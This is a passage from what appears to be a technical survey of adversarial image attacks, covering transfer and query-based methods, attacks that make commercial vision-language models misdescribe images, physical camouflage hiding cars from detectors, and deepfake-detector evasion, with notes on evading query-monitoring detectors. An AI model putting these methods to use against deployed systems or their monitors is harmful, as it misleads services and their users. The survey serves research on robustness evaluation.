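Many of these studies test few targets, and those targets are often similar in design to the surrogates. Testing an attack on one Inception network after building it on two others measures how well it transfers within a family of designs. The 17 targets in Zou and colleagues' study are a better sample, but all are public ImageNet classifiers.

Shared training data is harder to avoid. In most of these image tests, the surrogates and targets were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so a perturbation can succeed by exploiting features peculiar to that collection. A model that a company trains on private data may have different weaknesses. Reusing the competition's 1,000 images is also a risk, because researchers may have tuned their attacks to them over the years.

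Researchers also tune attacks unequally. They usually run older attacks with the settings from the original papers, chosen for other surrogates and budgets, but tune their own attack on the test at hand. Few comparisons give every attack the same computing time. Wang and colleagues add that some studies test images with fractional colour values, which an ordinary image file can't store. They recommend saving each image in a standard format before testing it.

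### Worst-case weights on unseen targets

When an attack targets a known set of models, giving more weight to the models that are harder to fool improves the attack's worst result across the set, as the min-max attack showed. Whether this also helps against an unseen model depends on what that model is like.

Suppose surrogates A and B respond only to the first coordinate of the perturbation and surrogate C only to the second, and the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm can be at most 1. An attack on the equal-weight average moves along (2, 1), to about (0.89, 0.45). A worst-case attack affects all three surrogates equally and moves to about (0.71, 0.71).

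| Push needed to fool the unseen model | Equal weights fool | Worst-case weights fool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | models like A and B | models like A, B and C |
| 0.8 | models like A and B | none |

Worst-case weighting protects the attacker against an unusual target, but uses budget that may be essential against a common one. It can be especially wasteful if the most resistant surrogate is itself unusual, like the fully connected network that received so much weight in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

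The experiments in this section offer only indirect evidence. Cao and colleagues' weighting rule comes closest to a worst-case attack. It raised success on the surrogates that were harder to fool, but other changes also contributed to the reported advantage on unseen networks. AdaEA and SMER adapt their weights for different reasons, and neither clearly beat equal weights in the 2026 benchmark. A direct test would change only the weights, keep the surrogates, loss and computing time the same, and report results separately for targets that resemble most of the surrogates and for those that don't.

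## Experiments with queries to the target

A query attacker can submit a perturbed image to the target and see how it responds, which a transfer attacker has to guess. A *score-based* attack uses the score that the target returns for each label, and a *label-only* attack uses only the top label. Neither needs a surrogate, but both may need hundreds or thousands of queries for each image.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

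*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a score-based attack as an attempt to bring the right label's lead over its best rival down to zero within a fixed number of queries. If $h(x)$ is that lead, the attacker can't compute its gradient but can measure its slope in any direction: query $x$, query a point slightly further along, subtract, and divide by the distance. This is a *finite difference*. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, average such slopes over $q$ random directions:

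$$\hat\nabla h(x) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{d\,\big[h(x+\mu u_i) - h(x)\big]}{\mu}\, u_i.$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, $\mu$ is a small distance, and each $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1. Suppose $d = 2$ and the true gradient is (3, 4). The direction (1, 0) contributes (6, 0) and the direction (0, 1) contributes (0, 8), and their average is (3, 4). The factor $d$ makes up for the small part of the gradient that each direction captures.

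Estimating the gradient from $q$ directions takes $q+1$ queries. Measuring every value of a 224-by-224 colour image separately would take 150,529 queries. With 100 random directions instead, the estimate typically lies about 88.5 degrees from the true gradient, so a small step along it lowers the lead only 2.6% as much as an equal step along the true gradient.

Attackers search a smaller space or reuse what they have already learned. According to Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, the Bandits attack reuses information from earlier steps and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Their own attack on large photographs finds a coarse 32-by-32-pixel perturbation and then enlarges it.

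### Random search and boundary walks

Random-search attacks do not use gradients. At each step, SimBA picks from a fixed list of perpendicular directions, tries adding the direction to the input and, if that fails, subtracting it, and keeps a change that makes the correct label less likely. Each step takes at most two queries, and *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) reports an average of about 1.4 to 1.5. Square Attack, the query-based attack in AutoAttack, adds random coloured squares and needs one query per step.

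Small changes to the original image give a label-only attacker no guidance, because they all return the same label. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original. A binary search with ten queries locates the decision boundary between the two images to within a thousandth of the distance separating them.

The attacker then has to move along the boundary to a closer point. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) traces how the methods for doing this developed. The Boundary Attack takes random steps and keeps those that stay on the wrong side. HSJA estimates which way the boundary faces by sampling points around it. Sign-OPT tries random changes of direction and records only whether each one brings the boundary nearer.

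### How many queries an attack needs

Early targeted attacks that searched over whole images could take millions of queries, and Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, put the number for direct query attacks at 10,000 or more. Label-only attacks still require thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks may need dozens, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026).

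Krone and colleagues compared three score-based attacks with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Their own attack, RIBA, trains a very small network to predict the target's response to a perturbation and uses that network to choose the next query. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet, and all attacks were untargeted.

| Target | Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
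|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
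| Vision transformer, ImageNet | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

The query counts leave out failed attacks, which makes SimBA look more efficient than it is. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries would raise its mean on Inception-v3 from 1,567 to about 2,850. The large gap between Square Attack's mean and median on the same network comes from a few difficult images. On the hardest 5% of images, Square Attack needed 2,779 queries on average and RIBA needed 2,069.

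RIBA can also send its queries in batches. On CIFAR-10, it needed 107 queries when sending them one at a time, or 13 batches of 64. Batching cut the number of rounds to about an eighth but raised the total to more than 800 queries, so it suits an attacker who is short of time rather than queries.

Totals like these also count every query equally. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) considers systems in which some answers cost the attacker more than others. It cites a label-only attack that makes about ten million queries for every 1,000 costly ones.

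*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks. It allowed 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack but 100,000 for a targeted one, because most targeted attacks would have failed on every image with the lower limit. The best attacks in both the score-based and label-only groups used surrogates as well as queries.

### BASES: searching over the weights of an ensemble

Cai, Song and colleagues introduced one of these combined attacks, BASES, in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*. The attacker searches over the weights of a surrogate ensemble instead of over pixels. With 20 surrogates, the search has 20 dimensions instead of 150,528.

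1. Give all surrogates equal weight. Run PGD on the weighted sum of their losses and send the resulting image to the target.
2. If the target gives the wanted answer, stop.
3. Pick one surrogate. Make one copy of the weights with that surrogate's weight raised and another with it lowered, and rescale each to sum to 1.
4. Run PGD again with each set of weights and send both images to the target.
5. Keep the weights and perturbation that give the lower loss on the target. Repeat from step 3 with another surrogate.

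The inner step needs no queries because the attacker owns the surrogates. The outer step costs two queries per change.

In a linear example of what the outer step can achieve, surrogate A responds to the first coordinate and surrogate B to the second. The perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm is at most 1. The target's weight vector is (0.96, 0.28), and it misclassifies the input when the perturbation's component along that vector exceeds 0.95.

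| Weights on A and B | Perturbation | Push on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.88 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | (0.83, 0.55) | 0.95 (just above the threshold) |
| 0.33, 0.67 | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.68 |

The attack with equal weights fails, but BASES finds a successful one with its next two queries. A min-max attack on A and B would stay at (0.71, 0.71), because that perturbation has the largest possible effect on whichever surrogate is harder to fool. BASES accepts a weaker effect on B because only the target's output matters. Its weights therefore measure how useful each surrogate is against one target, while a min-max attack puts weight on the surrogate that is hardest to fool. If the target depended on a third coordinate, no choice of weights would help BASES.

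#### Results and baselines

Cai and colleagues used 20 ImageNet networks as surrogates and allowed BASES up to 50 queries per image, compared with up to 500 for the competing attacks. These are the mean query counts and success rates for targeted attacks on 1,000 images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255.

| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODS | 261, 49.0% | 266, 49.7% | 270, 42.7% |
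| TREMBA | 92, 89.2% | 70, 90.5% | 100, 85.1% |
| GFCS | 101, 89.1% | 76, 95.2% | 86, 92.9% |
| BASES | 3.0, 95.9% | 1.8, 99.4% | 1.8, 99.7% |

All three competitors also use surrogate models. TREMBA searches the inputs of a generator trained on surrogates, GFCS follows surrogate gradients, and ODS looks for perturbations that change a surrogate's outputs in varied ways.

BASES needs fewer queries but more computation. With 20 surrogates, preparing one query took about 18 seconds on a single graphics card, so preparing three would take nearly a minute.

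BASES was also tested in untargeted attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, using 100 images and a smaller perturbation budget of 12/255. It changed the top label on 91% of the images with an average of 2.9 queries, compared with the 8 queries reported for TREMBA in a similar test. Any change of the top label counted as a success, which would include a switch to a broader or closely related term.

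#### How much of the success comes from the answers

The first query in BASES is an ordinary transfer attack with equal weights. For untargeted attacks on the three networks, BASES needed 1.2 queries on average, so at least 80% of the successes must have come on that first query. The target's answers mattered more in targeted attacks. In a test on 100 images, the success rate against VGG-19 rose from 54% on the first query to 96% after 50.

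That rise still doesn't show how much adjusting the weights helps, because each new query continues from the previous perturbation, which gives the inner attack more PGD steps, and also gives the attacker another attempt. Another experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests that these extra steps and attempts matter. They adjusted the weights using VGG-19's scores, stored the sequence of perturbed images, and tried them one by one on six other networks that returned only labels. Success against a large vision transformer rose from 18% to 63%, although none of its outputs had influenced the images. Success against the other five networks reached almost 100%.

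*TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark, compares such attacks with versions that never adjust to the target's responses. Across 17 combinations of surrogates and targets, some of them robust, it found that refining the attack with queries brought "little to no benefit". BASES shows that a large, well-chosen ensemble plus a few attempts can be very effective against ordinary ImageNet networks, but given this result, it is weaker evidence that the search over weights is the reason.

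### Attacking several black boxes with one perturbation

An attacker may be able to query each model in a set separately without seeing inside any of them. Liu and colleagues adapted the min-max attack to this case by replacing its true gradients with estimates from queries. Changing the weights that the attack assigns to the models needs no extra queries, because the attacker computes them from losses the models have already returned.

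Estimating the gradient for one image and $J$ models takes $J(q+1)$ queries per step, $J$ times as many as for a single model. The attacker can save queries on a model whose weight has fallen to zero, because its gradient no longer affects the step. One query per step is enough to check whether that model should be given weight again.

Liu and colleagues looked for one perturbation that would work on 40 ImageNet photographs, 20 from each of two classes, against both Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. They put separate weights on the four combinations of model and class. The paper gives the number of random directions as $q = 10$ in one sentence and $q = 100$ in the next. Each step would take $2 \times 40 \times 11 = 880$ queries with the lower figure and 8,080 with the higher.

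The perturbation fooled the networks on about 80% of the images in each combination. It must then have fooled both networks on at least 60% of the images, and probably on closer to 80%, because the same images tended to be difficult for both. The min-max attack did much better on the hardest combination than an attack on the average loss, and it came close to a white-box version that used true gradients. But the perturbation was built and tested on the same 40 images, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on new photographs.

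The convergence theorem contains an error term proportional to $d/q$, which extra steps do not reduce. For a 224-by-224 image and ten directions, $d/q$ is about 15,000, so the theorem provides little information about the image experiment. The evidence for the method is this one small test with two networks.

### When the black box is itself an ensemble

A service may combine several models and return only one answer. If it averages their scores, a finite difference measures the average of their slopes, and the attack needs no more queries than an attack on a single model. But the attacker can't see which members the perturbation has fooled. An average probability of 0.6 for the right label could come from two members at 0.6, or from one at 0.9 and one at 0.3.

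Seeing only the ensemble's combined score doesn't hinder an attacker who just needs to change the combined answer, but it does if the perturbation must fool every member, because both the min-max attack and the reverse hinge loss need each member's own score. A majority vote reveals even less. Its finite differences are usually zero, so the attacker has to take larger steps or use a label-only attack.

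#### Random selection and gradient estimates

If the service draws a member at random for each query, the two queries in a finite difference may reach different models. Suppose two equally likely members have scores of 2 and 1 at the current image, and both scores rise with a slope of 1 in the direction being tested. With a step size of $\mu = 0.005$, the attacker measures a slope of 1 if both queries reach the same member, and 201 or −199 if they reach different ones.

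The average over all possible draws is still the correct value, 1, but individual estimates are extremely noisy. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take 80,000 pairs of queries. With $\mu = 0.5$ it would take only eight pairs, but a neural network's slope may change over such a distance.

Random selection can also give the attacker information that averaging hides. In this example, repeated queries for the same image return either 2 or 1. After a small change they return either 2.005 or 1.005, so the attacker can easily match each answer to its member and measure the two slopes separately. The attacker could then target the members one at a time or together, as ARC and the lattice climber do. This requires precise scores that differ clearly between members, and it fails if the service returns only labels.

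An attacker who sees only labels needs repeated queries to tell whether a perturbation works well, because a single wrong answer shows only that it fooled one member. If each query has a 40% chance of reaching a member that the perturbation fools, an estimate of that chance from 100 queries has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

Repeated attempts can also help the attacker. A perturbation that fools the system half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. The robust accuracy of a randomised ensemble is calculated for a single attempt, so it overstates the protection of any system that lets people try again.

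Zheng and colleagues tested a related defence that adds random noise. It mostly made attacks take more queries and lowered their success only slightly, whereas adversarial training greatly lowered success without changing query counts much. Another defence, AAA, alters the returned scores to steer attackers in the wrong direction. It reduced the success of score-based attacks within a few queries but does not protect against label-only attacks.

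### Hidden random bits as a key

Shi and colleagues propose an ensemble that uses random, secret code words like a cryptographic key. As in the error-correcting ensemble described earlier, each label has a code word and each classifier predicts one digit of it, here plus or minus one. One classifier might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else, while another separates cats and trucks from everything else. The attacker may know the training data and method, but not the code words.

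The system refuses to answer if no code word is close enough to the classifiers' outputs. With 100 classifiers, two code words differ in about 50 places. If the system tolerates at most nine mismatches, an attacker has to change at least 32 outputs to get a wrong label accepted. Changing fewer may cause a refusal, which the researchers count as a successful defence.

Their security proof starts from an assumption about a single random classifier: any perturbation aimed at a given wrong label fails to change its output with a probability of at least $\delta$, even when the two labels have different signs. If the ensemble has $M$ classifiers and tolerates a share $r$ of mismatches, with $r < \delta/2$, the chance of fooling it into that label is at most

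$$e^{-2M(\delta/2 - r)^2}.$$

For $M = 500$, $\delta = 0.4$ and $r = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.005%. If the attacker accepts any of nine wrong labels, the bound is nine times as large, about 0.04%. The published bound leaves out this factor. If $\delta$ is only 0.2, the formula guarantees no protection.

Tests with 40 random classifiers on CIFAR-10 supported the assumption for most pairs of labels. The main exception was "frog", because many images were vulnerable to perturbations aimed at that label. Shi and colleagues suggest that frogs are so distinctive that a network learns a separate frog detector no matter how the labels are grouped.

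The proof also assumes that the attacker chooses all queries before seeing any answers, so it doesn't cover the Boundary Attack or any other method that chooses each query based on the last answer. Those attacks don't need the key. The code words stay fixed after training, so the ensemble has a fixed decision boundary that an attacker can follow using labels alone.

The experiments went slightly further than the proof by allowing ten rounds of queries, but the attack was weak. It trained a small two-layer network to imitate the ensemble, then took a single gradient-sign step on that network. Tramèr and colleagues broke the earlier error-correcting ensemble with stronger attacks, but they had access to its members' raw scores. Shi and colleagues' system hides those scores, so the earlier result doesn't settle how secure that system is.

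### Query results and transfer results as evidence

A transfer attack may fail because of the surrogates used, even when the target is vulnerable. Zheng and colleagues found that perturbations rarely transfer between ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although each kind can be attacked directly. Query attacks avoid this problem because they depend only on the target's outputs. Against one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, RIBA succeeded on 18% of 100 images, the same share as white-box PGD with 10,000 steps. A tester without access to the network's parameters could therefore have reached about the same estimate of its robustness, using a median of 414 queries per success.

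Query attacks can fail on a vulnerable model if the search is poor or the query limit is low, so the accuracy measured under attack is an upper estimate of accuracy under the strongest possible attack, as with white-box attacks. The results are also weak evidence about other models, since the search may exploit a weakness that only the target has. Only a transfer experiment can show that separately trained models share a weakness, or that an attacker can succeed without querying the target.

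The number of queries matters because a service can monitor them. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes a detector that looks for suspicious sequences of similar images. It flagged attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Square Attack's median of 67 queries on CIFAR-10 is well above the detector's average there, but its median of 31 on Inception-v3 is below the ImageNet average. BASES needs about three queries, so it would usually finish long before either average is reached, and a pure transfer attack sends the service only the final image.

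## Tests on deployed systems and physical objects

In a laboratory test, the researcher knows how the target prepares an image, which version of the model is running and what counts as an error. A commercial service hides most of this. The service may resize or compress an image before passing it to a model, it may use several models, and its owner may replace a model without notice. Many services also answer in free text, so someone has to decide whether an answer is wrong.

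### From labels to descriptions

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced SimBA, defined success against Google Cloud Vision as removing the original top three labels, because the service returns only its top labels. The later BASES test on the same service counted any change of the top label as a success, and the researchers in the Clarifai test judged labels by eye, so the three success rates are not comparable.

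*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) perturbed 100 ImageNet photographs using a single surrogate and submitted them to image search services. The attack succeeded on about 70% of them at the shopping sites Taobao and JD, and 53% at Google. All three services also run an object detector on the image, so a failure could come from the detector or the search model.

In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested Bard, a chatbot that had recently begun to accept images. They made perturbations using surrogate image encoders, the parts of a model that turn an image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Bard misdescribed 22% of the perturbed images and refused to answer on 5%, compared with 0% and 1% for unperturbed images. The attack also misled GPT-4V on 45% of images, Bing Chat on 26% and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot on 86%.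 They also found that Bard had separate detectors for faces and toxic images, so a refusal could have come from a detector rather than the model that wrote the descriptions.

*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* describes a similar test on Bard with 100 images from the 2017 competition. The surrogates were the image encoders of ViT-B/16, CLIP and BLIP-2, and the attack pushed each image's embedding as far as possible from the original. The researchers sorted Bard's errors into misdescribing the image, failing to see it and refusing to answer. Any wrong description counted as a misdescription, and causing one is much easier than making Bard give a description the attacker has chosen.

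### Three encoders and a chosen description

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tried to make commercial models describe one picture as if it were another. Their surrogates were three versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The three divide an image into square patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. If $f_j$ is encoder $j$, $x$ the original image and $x'$ the picture that the attacker wants the model to describe, the attack seeks

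$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \cos\big(f_j(T(x+\delta)),\ f_j(T'(x'))\big),$$

where $T$ and $T'$ are random crops. Each of the 300 steps works as follows.

1. Crop a random part of the perturbed image, covering at least half its area, and enlarge it to full size. Do the same with the other picture.
2. Compute both embeddings with each encoder, and average the three cosines between them.
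3. Take a gradient-sign step that raises the average, and return to the budget of 16/255.

Without the random crops, the embeddings of the two whole pictures became even more similar, but most attacks on the commercial models failed.

The main test used 100 pairs of pictures. The target model described both the perturbed image and the attacker's chosen picture, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score above 0.3 counted as success. The attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% against o1, 78% against Gemini 2.0, 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The "over 90%" in the paper's full title applies only to OpenAI's models.

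It also depends on a lenient threshold. The judge's instructions define scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme with different descriptions, and reserve higher scores for the same subject. A larger test with 1,000 images shows how much the threshold matters.

| Similarity required | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
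| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Li and colleagues added a second measure to reduce this ambiguity. People wrote several keywords for each chosen picture, GPT-4o searched for them in the target's description, and the researchers checked 20% of its decisions by hand. When GPT-4o was itself the target, its descriptions contained at least one keyword for 82% of the 100 images, but every keyword for only 13%.

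Removing one surrogate at a time gave the clearest evidence about the ensemble.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without the 14-pixel encoder | 66% | 39% | 17% |
| Without the 16-pixel encoder | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without the 32-pixel encoder | 91% | 81% | 3% |

The 32-pixel encoder was nearly useless against GPT-4o and Gemini but essential against Claude. An attacker who doesn't know how the target is built can use an ensemble to cover several possible designs, even if only one or two members help against a given target.

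### The 2026 tests

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that much of the 2025 attack's optimization is wasted. A vision transformer's patches lie on a fixed grid, so moving the crop by a few pixels changes what each patch contains. Gradients from two successive crops were nearly perpendicular even when the crops overlapped heavily.

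Their attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. If the crops' errors all have the same size, with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\bar\rho$, the variance of an average over $K$ crops is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

With ten crops and a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the average has 19% of the variance of a single crop. The attack also targets two more images that resemble the chosen one, and carries over part of each earlier step. Its surrogates are four CLIP encoders, two of them with 32-pixel patches.

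The main test again used 100 pairs, a budget of 16/255 and the 0.3 threshold, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge. Zhao and colleagues also reran several other attacks, including FOA-Attack and MPCAttack. FOA-Attack matches the embeddings of individual patches as well as whole images. MPCAttack uses three CLIP encoders, the image model DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small image-and-text model.

| Attack | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
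|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 attack | 85% | 88% | 95% | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| FOA-Attack | 87% | 92% | 97% | 22% | 45% | 44% |
| MPCAttack | 98% | 100% | 100% | 49% | 38% | 48% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 97% | 95% | 98% | 76% | 61% | 60% |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more surrogates | 99% | 99% | 99% | 83% | 75% | 73% |

The two extra surrogates, MPCAttack's DINOv2 and InternVL3 models, helped most against the target models that were hardest to fool. How the attack used its surrogates mattered more than which ones it used. With the same five surrogates as MPCAttack, M-Attack-V2 beat MPCAttack by 24 to 32 points on the three GPT-6 models.

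GPT-6.1 Sol is both judge and target, but the perturbed image can't directly affect its judgements because the judge compares two texts. It may still rate descriptions in its own style more highly.

The keyword measure has a different weakness, which is that some matches must be coincidences. AttackVLM, an older attack with one surrogate, succeeded on at most 5% of images against any of the six models, yet the models' descriptions matched at least one keyword for 11% to 18% of images.

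The perturbations were also sometimes visible. When people knew that some images were perturbed, they identified 42% of the perturbed ones and wrongly suspected only 2% of the originals. At half the budget, they identified 27%, and the attack succeeded on 44% to 51% of images against the GPT-6 models. At a quarter of the budget, its success rate against those models never exceeded 20%.

These tests cover only attacks that make a model misdescribe an image. Perturbations meant to defeat safeguards have transferred poorly between some image-and-text models, although *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) found that using a different surrogate could improve transfer.

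### What a closed target hides

The 2025 attack succeeded far more often against OpenAI's models than against Anthropic's. A year later, the same attack fooled Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 85% of images and the GPT-6 models on 24% to 40%. A change of judge can't easily explain why one company's rate rose while the other's fell. The companies may have changed their image encoders, training or preprocessing, but these success rates don't show which.

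Zhao and colleagues showed that preprocessing can make a large difference. They applied a defence to the perturbed images before submitting them to earlier commercial models.

| Preprocessing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG compression | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light cleaning with a generative model | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Heavy cleaning with a generative model | 7% | 6% | 8% |

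Ordinary compression would barely affect the attack on GPT-4o, but a hidden cleaning step could make a vulnerable model look robust. Heavy cleaning nearly redraws the image, so a service that used it could lose details its users care about.

Results can be hard to reproduce even within one paper. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 76%, 72% and 58% for M-Attack-V2 against GPT-6 Luna in different experiments with apparently the same settings. They used the services' defaults, which allow a model to answer the same question differently each time. The 18-point spread is as large as many of the differences between attacks. With 1,000 pairs, success fell to 61% against Luna, 53% against Astra and 52% against Sol, but M-Attack-V2 remained the strongest of the attacks tested at that scale.

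Comparisons can also be unfair to earlier methods. SGHA-Attack, another 2026 method, succeeded on only 1% to 4% of images in the rerun. Its designers had not released the generated reference images it normally uses, so Zhao and colleagues used the chosen picture itself instead.

Zhao and colleagues also used commercial models to help choose their surrogates, comparing possible ensembles by their success against GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. Two 32-pixel encoders succeeded on 70% of images against Claude and 59% against Gemini, while two 16-pixel encoders reached 16% against Claude and 91% against Gemini. The final set of four reached 67% against Claude and 97% against Gemini. The later GPT-6 results are a fairer test of transfer, because the attackers didn't use those models to choose surrogates.

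These studies show that an attacker with a few public encoders can often control how a commercial model describes an image, without querying that model while making the perturbation, and that attacks using dissimilar encoders work on more targets. They can't show how different the targets are from the surrogates. If a company built its image encoder from a model related to CLIP, a successful attack on its system would be much weaker evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar design.

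The published rates allow a rough estimate of success against all six commercial models at once. With the two extra surrogates, M-Attack-V2's failure rates on the six models add up to 72%. If every model received the same perturbed images, between 28% and 73% of those images fooled all six. A precise figure would require the results for each image.

### Camouflage for several detectors

An attack on a physical object must survive changes in distance, angle and light, and the attacker can alter only the object's surface. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a printed pattern for a car to hide it from several object detectors. A differentiable renderer computes how changes to the pattern would change each image of the car, which lets the attacker train the pattern on scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The pattern has no $\varepsilon$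 budget and is easy to see.

The training lowers the detectors' confidence that an object is present, flattens their internal responses to it, and smooths the pattern so a camera can still capture it. It also hides random parts of the pattern at each step so the attack doesn't depend on one small area.

Liu and colleagues choose their surrogates by *gradient cosine similarity*, the measure that Yang and colleagues used in their bounds on transfer. They average it over a sample of images, start with the least similar pair, and then repeatedly add the detector whose *highest* similarity to any chosen model is lowest. Suppose A and B are already in the set. Detector C has similarities of 0.50 and 0.15 to them, and detector D has 0.30 and 0.40. The method adds D because its highest similarity is 0.40, compared with 0.50 for C, even though C's average is lower. The procedure selected YOLOv3, ConvNeXt,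 Swin-T and ViTDet, which include both convolutional networks and transformers.

Dissimilar surrogates produce conflicting gradients, so the attack divides the pattern into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and adjusts the gradients within each square until they are perpendicular and equally long. It then adds the gradients, giving more weight to those from detectors that still find the car. Without the adjustment, a gradient ten times as long as another would dominate the sum, even if the two were already perpendicular.

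The attack counts as successful on an image if the detector's confidence falls below 50%.

| Test | Four surrogates | Other convolutional detectors | Other transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| Model car at 1:18 scale | 65.7% | 72.8% | 70.6% |

The attack did better on detectors outside the training set than on its own surrogates. The selection method may explain this, because it picks the most unusual detectors in a pool and leaves the more typical ones as test targets. Good results on those targets don't guarantee success against a detector unlike anything in the pool. The physical test used a small model car with a printed film, so it doesn't show how well the pattern would work on a full-sized car in traffic.

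Experiments with fewer surrogates support the choice of dissimilar models. Attacks built on two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, transferred far worse than attacks built on pairs of different designs. Adding a third and a fourth surrogate each improved the attack, but a fifth added little because its gradients resembled those of models already in the ensemble. With only one surrogate, however, Swin-T worked better than YOLOv3, partly because its gradients were more similar to those of the other detectors.

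Dissimilar surrogates do not always improve transfer. TACO, an earlier ensemble method, transferred worse than a single-surrogate method when the researchers gave it very different detectors. SMER and NAMEA did well on digital images in Zou and colleagues' tests but performed poorly when Liu and colleagues adapted them to camouflage. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their result suggests that a ranking from digital images may not hold for physical objects.

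The best controlled comparison keeps the surrogates fixed and changes only how the attack combines their gradients. Liu and colleagues used one object detector and one network that labels every pixel as surrogates, then measured average precision, a standard accuracy score, on Cascade R-CNN, which was not one of the surrogates. Average precision fell from 89.8 for an ordinary car to 41.2 with a plain sum of the gradients and 28.8 with the adjusted gradients.

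### Deepfake detectors under mismatch

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* studies five research models that distinguish real faces from faked ones. "DUMB" refers to an earlier framework that classifies attacks by whether attacker and defender share a dataset, model design and class balance. This study keeps the classes balanced and varies whether the dataset and model design match, which gives four cases. All attacks have an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 9/255. The table shows how often PGD made undefended detectors err.

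| | Same design | Different design |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| Different dataset | 65.1% | 66.7% |

In the "different dataset" cases, the attacker and defender both trained their models on the FaceForensics++ dataset, and only the attacked images came from another dataset, Celeb-DF-V2. These cases therefore don't test an attacker who lacks the defender's training data. The success rate also includes images that the detector would have misclassified without the attack, and these are more common in Celeb-DF-V2, which the detector wasn't trained on. With two equally common labels, random guessing would be wrong half the time.

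The researchers then retrained the detectors on a mixture of 80% clean and 20% perturbed images. The next table shows success averaged across PGD, the one-step gradient-sign attack and FPBA, which was designed for deepfake detectors and also alters an image's frequencies.

| Perturbations used in training | Same data, same design | Same data, different design | Different data, same design | Different data, different design |
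|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own design | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several surrogates | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| All three attacks, own design | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, several surrogates | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |
| FPBA, own design | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| FPBA, several surrogates | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |

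On the familiar collection, training on several surrogates gave much better protection against attacks from a different design. With all three attacks, their success rate fell from 20.1% to 6.2%, but the success rate of attacks from the same design rose from 1.1% to 5.2%. The attackers used the same five designs that supplied the training perturbations, so this gain may not extend to other designs.

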